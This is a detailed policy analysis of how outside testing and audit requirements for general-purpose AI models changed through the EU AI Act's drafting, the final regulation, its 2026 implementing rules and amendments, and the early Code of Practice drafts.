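In a paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government, Microsoft asked for the references to independent experts to be deleted. The paper welcomed the Parliament's "more targeted approach" and presented the deletion as one way to keep the requirements feasible. Without the references, providers could still have hired outside experts, but nothing in the article would have implied that they should.

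The US government took a milder position in its August non-paper, asking only for "sufficiently" independent experts. Corporate Europe Observatory presents this wording as support for the companies' position. The wording could also have been a practical concession, since fully independent experts were hard to find. The Observatory itself cites research showing that many European AI experts receive funding from large technology companies. Stanford CRFM used almost the same words when it asked the AI Office to certify that auditors were "sufficiently independent and qualified".

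Under Stanford CRFM's plan, a public authority would have decided whether an expert was independent enough. Article 28b had no approval procedure, so under the American wording each provider would have decided this for itself.

In an earlier non-paper, quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), the US government called risk-management duties for all general-purpose AI providers "very burdensome" and in some cases impossible to meet. In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments in which leading AI companies promised to help third parties find and report weaknesses in their systems. Brakel and Uuk noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both acknowledged the need for independent audits before launch. These positions are consistent if the US government objected to compulsion and to the burden of the EU's particular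 rules, not to outside testing itself.

In its non-paper, Google asked the negotiators to reject a separate tier for widely used general-purpose systems. It would have accepted a tier for the most capable foundation models if performance tests defined it and voluntary codes settled the details. Corporate Europe Observatory's account implies a more absolute position, reporting that Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. Google proposed that the Commission draw up a voluntary code of practice with industry and AI experts. The code could have included outside testing, but Google named only internal red-teaming as an example of what companies might do.

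### Who got the meetings

Industry had far more contact with lawmakers than the groups that wanted outside checks did. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, or 67 percent, up from 56 percent in 2019–2022. About one in ten were with civil society.

The count used data collected on 12 October 2023 by Parltrack, a project that tracks the Parliament's work. The Observatory included a meeting if its title or a related field mentioned AI or a similar phrase in any language. It classified the lobbyists from public information, leaving the category blank if it found none. The figures therefore leave out unregistered meetings, those with vague titles and everything after mid-October. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before the Parliament's vote in June, so the figures are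 better evidence of access during the drafting of Article 28b than during the trilogues.

The imbalance was greater at the Commission. Senior officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff. The Observatory did not explain how it classified the Commission meetings.

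The Observatory calls itself a "research and campaign group" in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), so it is not a neutral source. Its count of Parliament meetings is still useful because it published the method and the data. But the count does not prove influence, because it does not record what a company asked for or whether anyone agreed. The industry category also includes companies and associations that wanted different things, such as DIGITALEUROPE and the smaller technology firms.

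The Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the closed talks. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported that negotiators were discussing tiers, the company urged them to regulate only the most capable foundation models. The Observatory's conclusion is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't establish it, because Google had already asked in early September for rules that applied only to the most capable models in high-risk uses.

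## How did the external checks shrink between October and December 2023?

In October 2023, the Spanish presidency of the Council suggested that outsiders should test the most capable foundation models before release and audit their providers afterwards. The text that negotiators provisionally agreed on in early December still required testing, but companies could do it themselves. The presidency's October paper and its proposal of 28 November are official Council documents. The drafts in between and the December text reached the public only through leaks and summaries by journalists and law firms, so their contents are less certain.

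### The October plan

The Commission was the first to propose two tiers of rules for foundation models, which it did orally at a trilogue on 2 and 3 October. All foundation models should follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and those with a significant impact might face further duties, including third-party audits. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays this from the French news outlet Contexte, whose source equated the audits with red-teaming. A Parliament official also told TIME that the two tiers were the Commission's idea. Contexte's report weakens Corporate Europe Observatory's conclusion that Microsoft had inside knowledge when it wrote about a stricter tier on 13 October, because the report had appeared ten days earlier.

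Negotiators backed a tiered approach but had not yet put it in writing, according to Gulf News. On 17 October, the presidency set it out in a paper for the member states' ambassadors. The paper described "landing zones" for a deal on foundation models but did not yet include draft articles on them. Under this approach, every provider of a foundation model would document the model's training process, including the results of internal red-teaming, and evaluate the model with standardised protocols.

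The presidency added two external checks for "very capable" models. External "vetted red-testers" would regularly look for the model's weaknesses before release, and again if the provider retrained it, and the AI Office would receive the results. After release, independent auditors or researchers would carry out regular compliance controls organised by the AI Office.

The plan filled several gaps in Article 28b. The AI Office would approve red-testers and keep a register from which providers could choose, a system modelled on the "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office, not the provider, would organise the compliance controls, so a company could not have replaced a critical auditor as X later did. The presidency also suggested a levy on providers in the stricter tiers to pay for the extra staff.

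However, auditors would check only the transparency duties. They could establish that a provider had evaluated and documented its model, but would not judge whether the model was safe enough. In the paper's governance section, the presidency wrote that the AI Office "can involve" independent auditors, which suggests that the office's own staff might sometimes have done the checks.

It is also unclear how many models the top tier would have covered. The presidency defined "very capable" models as those that went beyond the current state of the art. It wanted a threshold based on the computing power expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025, but did not give a number. The leading models of October 2023 might therefore have fallen outside the top tier.

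The presidency also wanted external red-teaming for general-purpose AI systems "used at scale", meaning those with about 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. A popular chatbot could therefore have needed external red-teaming even if its underlying model was not "very capable".

### The first softening

The trilogue of 24 October ended without agreement on this plan. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported progress, and the law firm Taylor Wessing writes that a deal on tiers seemed likely. But in a note of 24 November, the presidency recorded that the negotiators had only explored possible solutions for foundation models and had agreed on nothing. These accounts are compatible if the negotiators liked the idea of tiers but had not settled what each tier would require. The Council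 and the Parliament had discussed the proposed outside checks, but neither had formally accepted them.

The presidency then began drafting the rules. According to Taylor Wessing, a text of 5 November would have made providers of the most powerful models register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and meet "auditing obligations". The Council and the Parliament still disagreed about how to identify these models. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force, but the Parliament wanted them written into the law itself.

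On 7 November the presidency proposed a system for supervising foundation models. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, says that "high-impact" models would undergo adversarial evaluations by "internal or qualified external red teams". Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that the Commission would audit foundation models and could delegate the audits to independent auditors or vetted red-testers.

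Akin describes the adversarial evaluations as something the Commission would have to use, so it is unclear whose staff the "internal" teams would be. They were probably the provider's, since the presidency had used "internal red teaming" in that sense in October. On this reading, the word "or" meant that providers no longer had to let outsiders test a model before release. The plan still included vetted red-testers, but now only as people the Commission could hire for an audit.

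This change came before France, Germany and Italy halted the talks, so that halt cannot fully explain the loss of external testing. The presidency had asked all the governments for early feedback on its October paper, and some may have objected in private. Google had also asked negotiators for internal red-teaming that month. Either kind of pressure could account for the new wording, which nobody involved has publicly explained.

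### The revolt of the three largest countries

According to Taylor Wessing, governments opposed any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the Parliament's team then walked out of a negotiating meeting because the presidency no longer had a clear mandate. Taylor Wessing places the walkout at the same meeting as the objections. Table.Media dates it to Friday, 10 November, as does Kai Zenner, who advised Axel Voss and was among those who left. Working parties are internal to the Council, so there were probably two meetings.

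Zenner told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that on that Friday he would have put the law's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%". France and Germany led the opposition.

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal joint paper to the other governments. It soon leaked, and Euractiv (2023) and Table.Media both reported its main demand, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three governments shared the industry's view that risk depends on how people use a model. They wanted no rules for foundation models in the law and no sanctions at first. Table.Media reported that they saw this as a temporary arrangement that would avoid untested legal standards.

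Developers would have had to publish model cards, short documents that describe how a model works, what it can do and its limits. According to the news summary *Germany, France, and Italy Unite Reach Joint Agreement Reached on Future Regulation*, a governance body could have helped write guidelines and checked how companies used the cards. Sanctions might have followed later. An outside body would therefore have reviewed a company's description of its model, but the reports don't mention outsiders testing the model itself.

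They also do not mention any specific objection to external red-teaming. The three governments opposed binding duties for foundation models in general, so they were unlikely to accept a duty to hire outside testers. Their position also made it hard for the presidency, which negotiated on behalf of all the governments, to defend even the weaker text of early November.

### The Commission's compromise

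The Commission circulated its own text on 19 November, one day after the joint paper. It kept two tiers but weakened the duties in them, according to Taylor Wessing. It also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All providers would have to document their models with model cards. Models with "systemic risk" would face additional monitoring obligations, and the Commission wanted to identify these models initially by the computing power used in training. The Commission would draw up non-binding codes of practice to help providers comply, and the text did not mention sanctions.

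The Commission had thus taken model cards and codes from the three governments and tiers from the earlier plan. Taylor Wessing's summary of this version mentions no external red-teaming or independent audits. The summary may be incomplete, but the official text that followed nine days later did not make either one a duty for providers.

Members of the Parliament met the Council and the Commission on 21 November, and the Commission's text became the basis for negotiation. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that they met again on 27 November and made no progress. The Parliament's negotiators accepted that there could be a code, but they also wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. They suggested that the AI Office could examine the technical documentation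 and evaluate the model. The presidency said it would not go beyond codes of conduct.

By this point the Parliament's demands had changed, and its negotiators were asking for compulsory tests and a public authority with the power to evaluate models. Agence Europe reports no request for independent experts or private auditors, although the Parliament's June text had named independent experts.

### What Council document 16097/23 required

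The presidency sent its proposal to the ambassadors the next day as Council document 16097/23, because it needed a new mandate for the trilogue of 6 December. In the covering note, it told the governments that the rules for models contained "only very limited obligations". The first annex set out the providers' duties and the second set out the Commission's powers.

Article C required every provider of a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods. The presidency's October paper had proposed the same duty for all foundation models. The provider could hire an outside firm for the evaluation or have its own staff do it. Providers also had to keep technical documentation of the testing process and the results.

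Article D added four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider had to

- engage with the Commission on drawing up codes of practice;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

None of these duties required internal or external adversarial testing. A provider might have needed some tests to assess systemic risks properly, but it could have chosen the tests and who ran them. In October, the main difference between the tiers had been that outsiders would examine the most capable models, but now the evaluation duty was the same in both tiers.

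Providers could demonstrate compliance by following a Commission-approved code of practice, which would have given them a legal presumption of conformity. Companies that did not sign could rely on "alternative adequate means", including other self-regulatory schemes. France, Germany and Italy did not get everything they wanted, because the duties were in the law and the Commission could impose fines. But the codes would have determined much of what those duties meant in practice.

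The presidency's list of technical documentation did mention outside testing. It asked for a description, "where applicable", of any measures for "(internal and/or external) adversarial testing". A provider that had hired red-teamers would have described their work, but one that had done no adversarial testing could have argued that the item did not apply. The Commission would have learned what testing companies were doing, but the item did not require them to do any.

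The presidency also set a high computing threshold for the top tier, at 10^26 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training). A model could instead qualify if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it, and the AI Office could designate others. The business-user test came from the October plan for systems used at scale. It might have brought in widely used models below the computing threshold, but it no longer came with external red-teaming.

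The second annex contained the one remaining role for outside evaluators, in another article labelled E. The Commission or the AI Office could conduct an "ex-post evaluation" of a model, either to check the provider's compliance when the information requested from it was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. They could appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on their behalf.

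These experts would have had stronger guarantees than the Parliament's June text offered. They could not have ties to any provider of AI models or systems, and the Commission would set the procedure for choosing them. The Commission could demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means and fine a provider that refused. If the evaluation raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The October paper had also allowed the AI Office to suspend a model as a last resort.

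But the Commission did not have to use the power. Before doing so, it had to consult a board of member-state representatives, and it could begin with a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. In October, the presidency had planned for outsiders to examine every very capable model routinely. Under the November text, a model could stay on the market for years without outside testing if nothing prompted the Commission to act. If a model did cause concern, experts who answered to the Commission would probably have evaluated it more independently than a red-tester whom the provider had picked from a register.

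The presidency also drafted an explanatory recital for models built into very large platforms or search engines. It would have presumed that their providers met the corresponding duties of the AI Act by following the risk rules of the Digital Services Act, unless other significant systemic risks emerged. Those platforms already faced yearly independent audits, so auditors might have examined some models indirectly. But the audits would have covered the platforms' duties, and the recital would not have affected models sold only to businesses.

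The presidency asked the governments whether they could be flexible on two details of the model rules: energy consumption in the codes and an exemption for open-source models. It did not ask whether they could accept external testing. The ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*. Table.Media reported that France still wanted "regulated self-regulation" around that time, while others were somewhat more flexible.

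### What the Parliament recovered in December

On 5 December, Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state who chaired the Council side, said the governments had "enough flexibility" to negotiate, according to Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023). The final trilogue began the next afternoon. By early 7 December the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI, IAPP reported. They argued about other subjects, especially law enforcement, until they reached a political agreement on 8 December.

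The terms are known in detail from a leaked draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), with a file name dated 6 December. It is the fourth version and still has passages in brackets, so the final wording may have differed. Its main points match press reports of 7 December, including AIPressRoom's *EU ‘final’ talks to fix AI rules to run into second day*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. This is limited confirmation, because TechCrunch also relied on a leaked proposal, possibly the same one.

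The leaked draft differed from the presidency's text of 28 November in three ways that affected testing. Providers of models with systemic risk now had to "conduct and document adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The computing threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The draft also narrowed the duty to evaluate a model, which now applied only to the top tier. Other providers still had to document their testing and its results, which may be why TechCrunch listed testing and evaluation among the duties for all providers.

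No public record shows which side asked for each change, but most of the additions match demands the Parliament's negotiators made on 27 November. They obtained binding duties on evaluation and testing, and providers in the top tier would also have to report their models' energy consumption. The AI Office could request the technical documentation. The code of practice would give providers less protection, because only compliance with an official European standard would now create a presumption of conformity, and the Commission could write its own rules if the code was late or inadequate.

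The lower threshold was a smaller victory for the Parliament than the tenfold difference suggests. TechCrunch judged that very few existing models would meet even 10^25 and that Mistral's lobbying appeared to have softened the rules. Having 10,000 business users also no longer put a model in the top tier automatically. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), quoting Euractiv, says the number of business users became one of the criteria the AI Office could consider when designating a model. The Parliament had started in June with duties for every foundation model, so it had regained ground only compared with late November.

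Article D of the leaked draft does not restore the October plan's vetted red-testers or its regular independent compliance controls. It does not specify who must carry out the adversarial testing, so a provider could use its own red team. Third parties appear only in a paragraph on trade secrets, which requires providers and authorities to protect confidential information from them.

None of the negotiators is on record explaining why they restored testing without outside testers, but the Parliament may have considered this an acceptable trade. Its own June text had not made independent experts compulsory, and the Commission's power to appoint them after release, which is also in the final Act, offered another way to get an outside opinion. Time was also short, because Spain's presidency would end in December and European elections were due the following June.

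The leaked draft left the details of risk assessment to the code of practice. The code could call for outside evaluators, but the draft did not require it to.

The table follows the checks from draft to draft. "Leaked" and "reported" mark the texts that the institutions did not publish at the time.

| Date (2023) | Author | Which models | What check | Internal or external | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
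| 2–3 October (reported) | Commission, orally | Foundation models and general-purpose systems with significant impact | Evaluation or third-party audits | External, for the audits | Not reported |
| 17 October | Spanish presidency | "Very capable" foundation models; red-teaming also for systems used at scale | Red-teaming before release and compliance controls afterwards | External | AI Office |
| 5–7 November (reported) | Spanish presidency | "High-impact" foundation models; audits for foundation models generally | Adversarial evaluation and Commission audits | Red teams internal or external; the Commission may delegate audits to outsiders | Commission |
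| 18 November (leaked) | France, Germany and Italy | All foundation models | Model cards under a code of conduct | Internal, with a possible outside check of the cards | Possibly a governance body; no sanctions at first |
| 19 November (reported) | Commission | Models with systemic risk | Additional monitoring obligations | No outside check reported | No sanctions reported |
| 28 November | Spanish presidency | All general-purpose AI models; top tier from 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users | Model evaluation by every provider; optional Commission evaluation afterwards | Provider's choice; the Commission may appoint independent experts | Commission, through the AI Office |
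| 6–7 December (leaked) | Trilogue negotiators | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Model evaluation and adversarial testing | Provider's choice | Commission and AI Office |

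## What outside checks does the final AI Act require?

The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not require any provider of a general-purpose AI model to hire an outside tester or auditor. In wording close to the leaked draft of December 2023, it requires providers in the top tier to test their models, but they can do this themselves. The European Commission can also examine a model, using its own staff or independent experts, but it decides whether and when to do so.

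### Testing by the provider

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Providers must also assess and mitigate those risks more generally, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

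The article does not specify who runs the tests, so a provider can use its own staff, a contractor or both. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page supports this reading, calling for testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The recital adds that providers should evaluate a model in particular before it first goes on the market, which the article does not mention.

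The recital's word "appropriate" is generally a weak basis for arguing that some capabilities are so dangerous that they require an independent test. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot add a duty to it, and "state of the art" in Article 55 describes the protocols and tools, not the people who use them. Outsiders have a weaker place in the final Act than in the Parliament's text of June 2023, which at least named independent experts in the article itself.

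Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until an official European standard exists. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. If the Commission found a company's in-house tests inadequate, hiring an outside evaluator might be the easiest way to satisfy it.

### What the provider must document

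Annex XI of the Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) lists the technical documentation that providers must keep. Top-tier providers must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics, and method for identifying the model's limitations. "Where applicable", they must also describe their measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing".

The Spanish presidency drafted almost the same item in November 2023, when adversarial testing was still optional. Article 55 now requires adversarial testing, so every top-tier provider should have tests to describe, even if only its own staff ran them.

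The Commission can request this documentation to find out whether outsiders have tested a model. But neither Article 55 nor Annex XI requires the provider to publish it, so without the database entries that the Parliament had wanted, the public may have to rely on what the provider chooses to disclose.

### What Article 56 leaves to the Code

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages the drafting of codes of practice and may invite providers to sign them. The codes should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks. These measures must be proportionate to the risks and reflect their severity and probability. Independent experts and civil society groups may support the drafting.

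The list does not mention outside evaluators, but "procedures and modalities" can easily cover who tests a model. The legislators therefore allowed the drafters of a code to call for outside testing but did not require them to. The July 2025 Code includes a rule on external evaluation, with exceptions, for providers that sign its safety chapter.

Article 56 also lets the Commission adopt common rules through an implementing act if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Unlike a code, these rules would bind non-signatories. But they would have to implement the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so if they required outside testing, a provider could challenge that as a new duty the legislators had not approved.

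### How the Commission can examine a model

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of the Office that are designed to escalate: requesting information, evaluating a model and requiring measures. An alert from scientists can start the process, and fines can enforce it.

Article 68 created a scientific panel of independent experts, whose tasks include alerts about systemic risks, according to the Commission's call for members (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has recruited 60 experts, according to its page on the panel. The panel may issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the top tier (European Commission, *Article 90*). It must give its reasons and describe the facts. At least a simple majority of the members must agree (Springlex, *Article 18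 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), which would mean 31 votes on a panel of 60.

The panel cannot force an investigation, because Article 90 says only that the European Commission "may" use its powers, although the Commission's *Recital 163* page says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The panel also cannot demand documents from a provider, so it depends on the Commission for confidential information.

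Under Article 91, the European Commission can request a provider's technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. It can also request information on behalf of the scientific panel if this is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board of member states. It may do so if it lacks the information to judge compliance, or to investigate a top-tier model's systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, and request access to the model and its source code. The article's text closely follows the presidency's draft of November 2023.

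The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. The Commission can request the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves), access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It may ask for at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. The law firm CMS had described similarly extensive access in the draft, so the Commission kept this part after its public consultation.

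The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum connection speed. The Commission can also order the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the provider to learn which tests they use and prepare a model for those tests.

The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. The provider can object to an expert but cannot choose one. When judging independence, the Commission must consider whether experts share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could still make experts hard to find, because the firms with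 the most experience of testing frontier models are likely to have worked for the companies that build them.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers mitigation measures during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding.

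Under this article, the Commission can require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the testing duty. Read literally, it does not let the Commission order a provider to carry out adversarial testing that it has skipped. Under the broader recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through requests for measures. The Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55, so the omission makes enforcement more awkward but does not prevent it.

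The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to its model or fails to carry out a required measure. It must take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

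Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years to act, although steps such as requesting access to the model restart that period.

In an urgent case, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs an initial finding that the provider has broken the law and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim orders, so a provider might argue that an implementing regulation cannot create this power.

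### An examination only when the Commission wants one

In some respects, a Commission evaluation would be tougher than the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The provider cannot pick the examiner, and the evaluators can study the model itself.

A routine audit can find problems that nobody suspected, but the AI Office may never examine a model if its provider's documents look complete and the scientific panel has issued no alert. The panel can gather information on its own initiative, for instance by testing the public version of a model, but this might not reveal how the model behaves without its safeguards or what the provider's internal tests found.

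The timing also differs. The Commission's evaluation power seems best suited to models already available, because the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Without the outside red-teaming in the Spanish presidency's October plan, customers may start using a model that only its provider has tested.

The law also does not specify what an evaluation must produce. Unlike the DSA's audit rules, neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires a public report, a formal opinion or a finding by a certain date.

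The case for examining models selectively is that there are few qualified evaluators and the Commission can send them where the risk seems greatest. The possibility of an examination might also encourage providers to test their models properly, even if they are never examined, but only if they think the Commission is reasonably likely to use its power.

The Commission could choose to examine models more regularly. The Act allows it to investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert, which leaves room for other reasons. The AI Office could arguably consult the Board and evaluate every top-tier model on a regular schedule, which would come close to the compliance controls that the Spanish presidency proposed in October 2023. The Office would need the staff and the political will, and a later Commission could drop the practice without changing the law.

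### High-risk systems and notified bodies

The Act requires outside assessments before sale only for some AI systems with specific uses. As in the 2021 proposal, these are some biometric systems and AI in products that already need a third-party check.

A high-risk system built on a foundation model could need an outside assessment even though the model itself does not. The assessor would judge whether the system met the rules for its intended use. It might test the model's behaviour, but it would have no duty to investigate whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

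The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It lists codes that define what each notified body is qualified to assess. One code covers generative AI *systems*, including those based on GPAI models, but no code covers the models themselves. The amendment also clarifies that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system. If the rules for that product allow self-assessment based on official standards, the manufacturer can self-assess, provided it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

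The Commission is now responsible for arranging any compulsory third-party assessment of some AI systems that the AI Office supervises. It must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider pays them directly. This role is closer to the one Stanford CRFM wanted the AI Office to have in audits of high-impact models, but it does not cover the models themselves.

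### The law in December 2026

The duties for GPAI providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office's power to evaluate models began a year after the duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. During that year the AI Office could talk to providers informally but could not compel them to cooperate.

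The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that the implementing regulation entered into force eight days after the Commission's power to evaluate models took effect. By December 2026, the Commission had both that power and detailed rules for using it.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus enters into force |
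| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to request information, evaluate models, require measures and impose fines |
| 10 August 2026 | Detailed rules on evaluations and proceedings |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for GPAI models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, policing and biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | Main rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

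The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the main high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. Many high-risk duties had been due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for GPAI models, even though those rules also relied on testing methods that were still being developed.

The Omnibus did not change the core rules for GPAI models. Articles 51 to 55, which define the top tier and set providers' duties, stayed the same, as did Articles 88 to 94 on supervision, Article 101 on fines and Annex XI on documentation. The legislators therefore added no outside audit of models and did not weaken the Commission's power to evaluate them.

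The AI Act's original text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, let the Commission approve a code of practice through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Omnibus removed this power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity. It is unclear whether "general validity" would have bound companies that had not signed, but the deletion removes that possibility. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate and must publish its assessment. It also keeps its fallback power to adopt common rules.

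Another amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources". In a recital, the legislators add that the office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. This requirement could affect outside checks more than a change to Article 92 would, because the office needs people who can run an evaluation or supervise the experts it appoints. The text sets no minimum budget or staffing level.

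The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over AI *systems* whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. With some exceptions, it alone now supervises these systems. It can inspect business premises in the EU, question staff, and appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it monitor compliance. Articles 91 and 92 give it no comparable right to enter a model provider's premises.

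These powers could indirectly help the AI Office supervise models, because leading developers also sell chatbots built on their own models. The Office may use what it learns from such an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes arguably include enforcing the rules for models. It would still need a reason connected with the duties that apply to the system before it could begin an inspection, and it could not use the power simply to audit a provider's compliance with Article 55.

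Some AI systems are, or are built into, very large platforms or search engines under the DSA. For these systems, which now include ChatGPT, the Omnibus treats the DSA's risk assessments and yearly audits as the "first point of entry". The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

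## How did outside evaluators return in the drafts of the Code of Practice?

The AI Act lets providers test their own models, so any wider role for outside evaluators had to come from the Code of Practice. The experts who drafted the Code included such a role in their first version, in November 2024, and in every later one, but they repeatedly changed when a company could forgo outside evaluators. The leading companies wanted to decide that themselves, while several campaign groups and think tanks wanted almost no exceptions.

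### Who wrote the Code, and who had to sign it

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs signed the drafts. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance, whose part of the Code included outside assessment. Rishi Bommasani, who had scored providers against the Parliament's text in 2023, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

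About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including representatives of the member states, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The chairs gave them only two weeks to comment on the first draft and 19 days to comment on the third. The chairs still received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

The companies had more bargaining power than the other participants because the Code was voluntary. If the leading developers had refused to sign, the AI Office would have had to judge each company's own way of complying, and the commitments on outside assessment would have bound nobody. The chairs held separate workshops for providers throughout the process. In March 2025 they planned extra workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build on the models.

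This power had limits, because companies that did not sign still had to comply with the Act. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* also suggested that the Commission could make the external tests legally binding by declaring the code generally valid, a power it has since lost. Even companies that did not plan to sign therefore had a reason to contest the wording.

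### The first draft: testing by default

Sub-Measure 17.1 of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have had signatories "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of any model in the top tier. The chairs suggested testers "such as" the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators. In the Parliament's Article 28b, "such as" had made the use of experts optional, but here it only introduced examples of who they might be, so signatories would still have needed some independent testing.

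The clause was more a starting point for discussion than a finished rule, and it left unclear how much testing would be "sufficient". The chairs asked participants when outside assessment would be appropriate, when it might be unnecessary or counterproductive, and who would count as an appropriate evaluator. They also asked how the Code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

The draft also covered release decisions. Each signatory would have a Safety and Security Framework, a document setting out how it manages systemic risks. The framework would have to specify when a decision to develop or release a model needed input or authorisation from outsiders, including government bodies such as the AI Office. The chairs did not prescribe any cases that required authorisation, but the passage may help explain why companies feared that outside testing would become a system of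 official approval.

### The second draft: two triggers

The chairs narrowed the commitment five weeks later, in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Under Measure 16.1, signatories would commit to "having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" before release, but only for some of the systemic risks they had identified. Either of two conditions would bring a risk within the commitment:

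- the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market;
- the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because it needed sensitive national security information.

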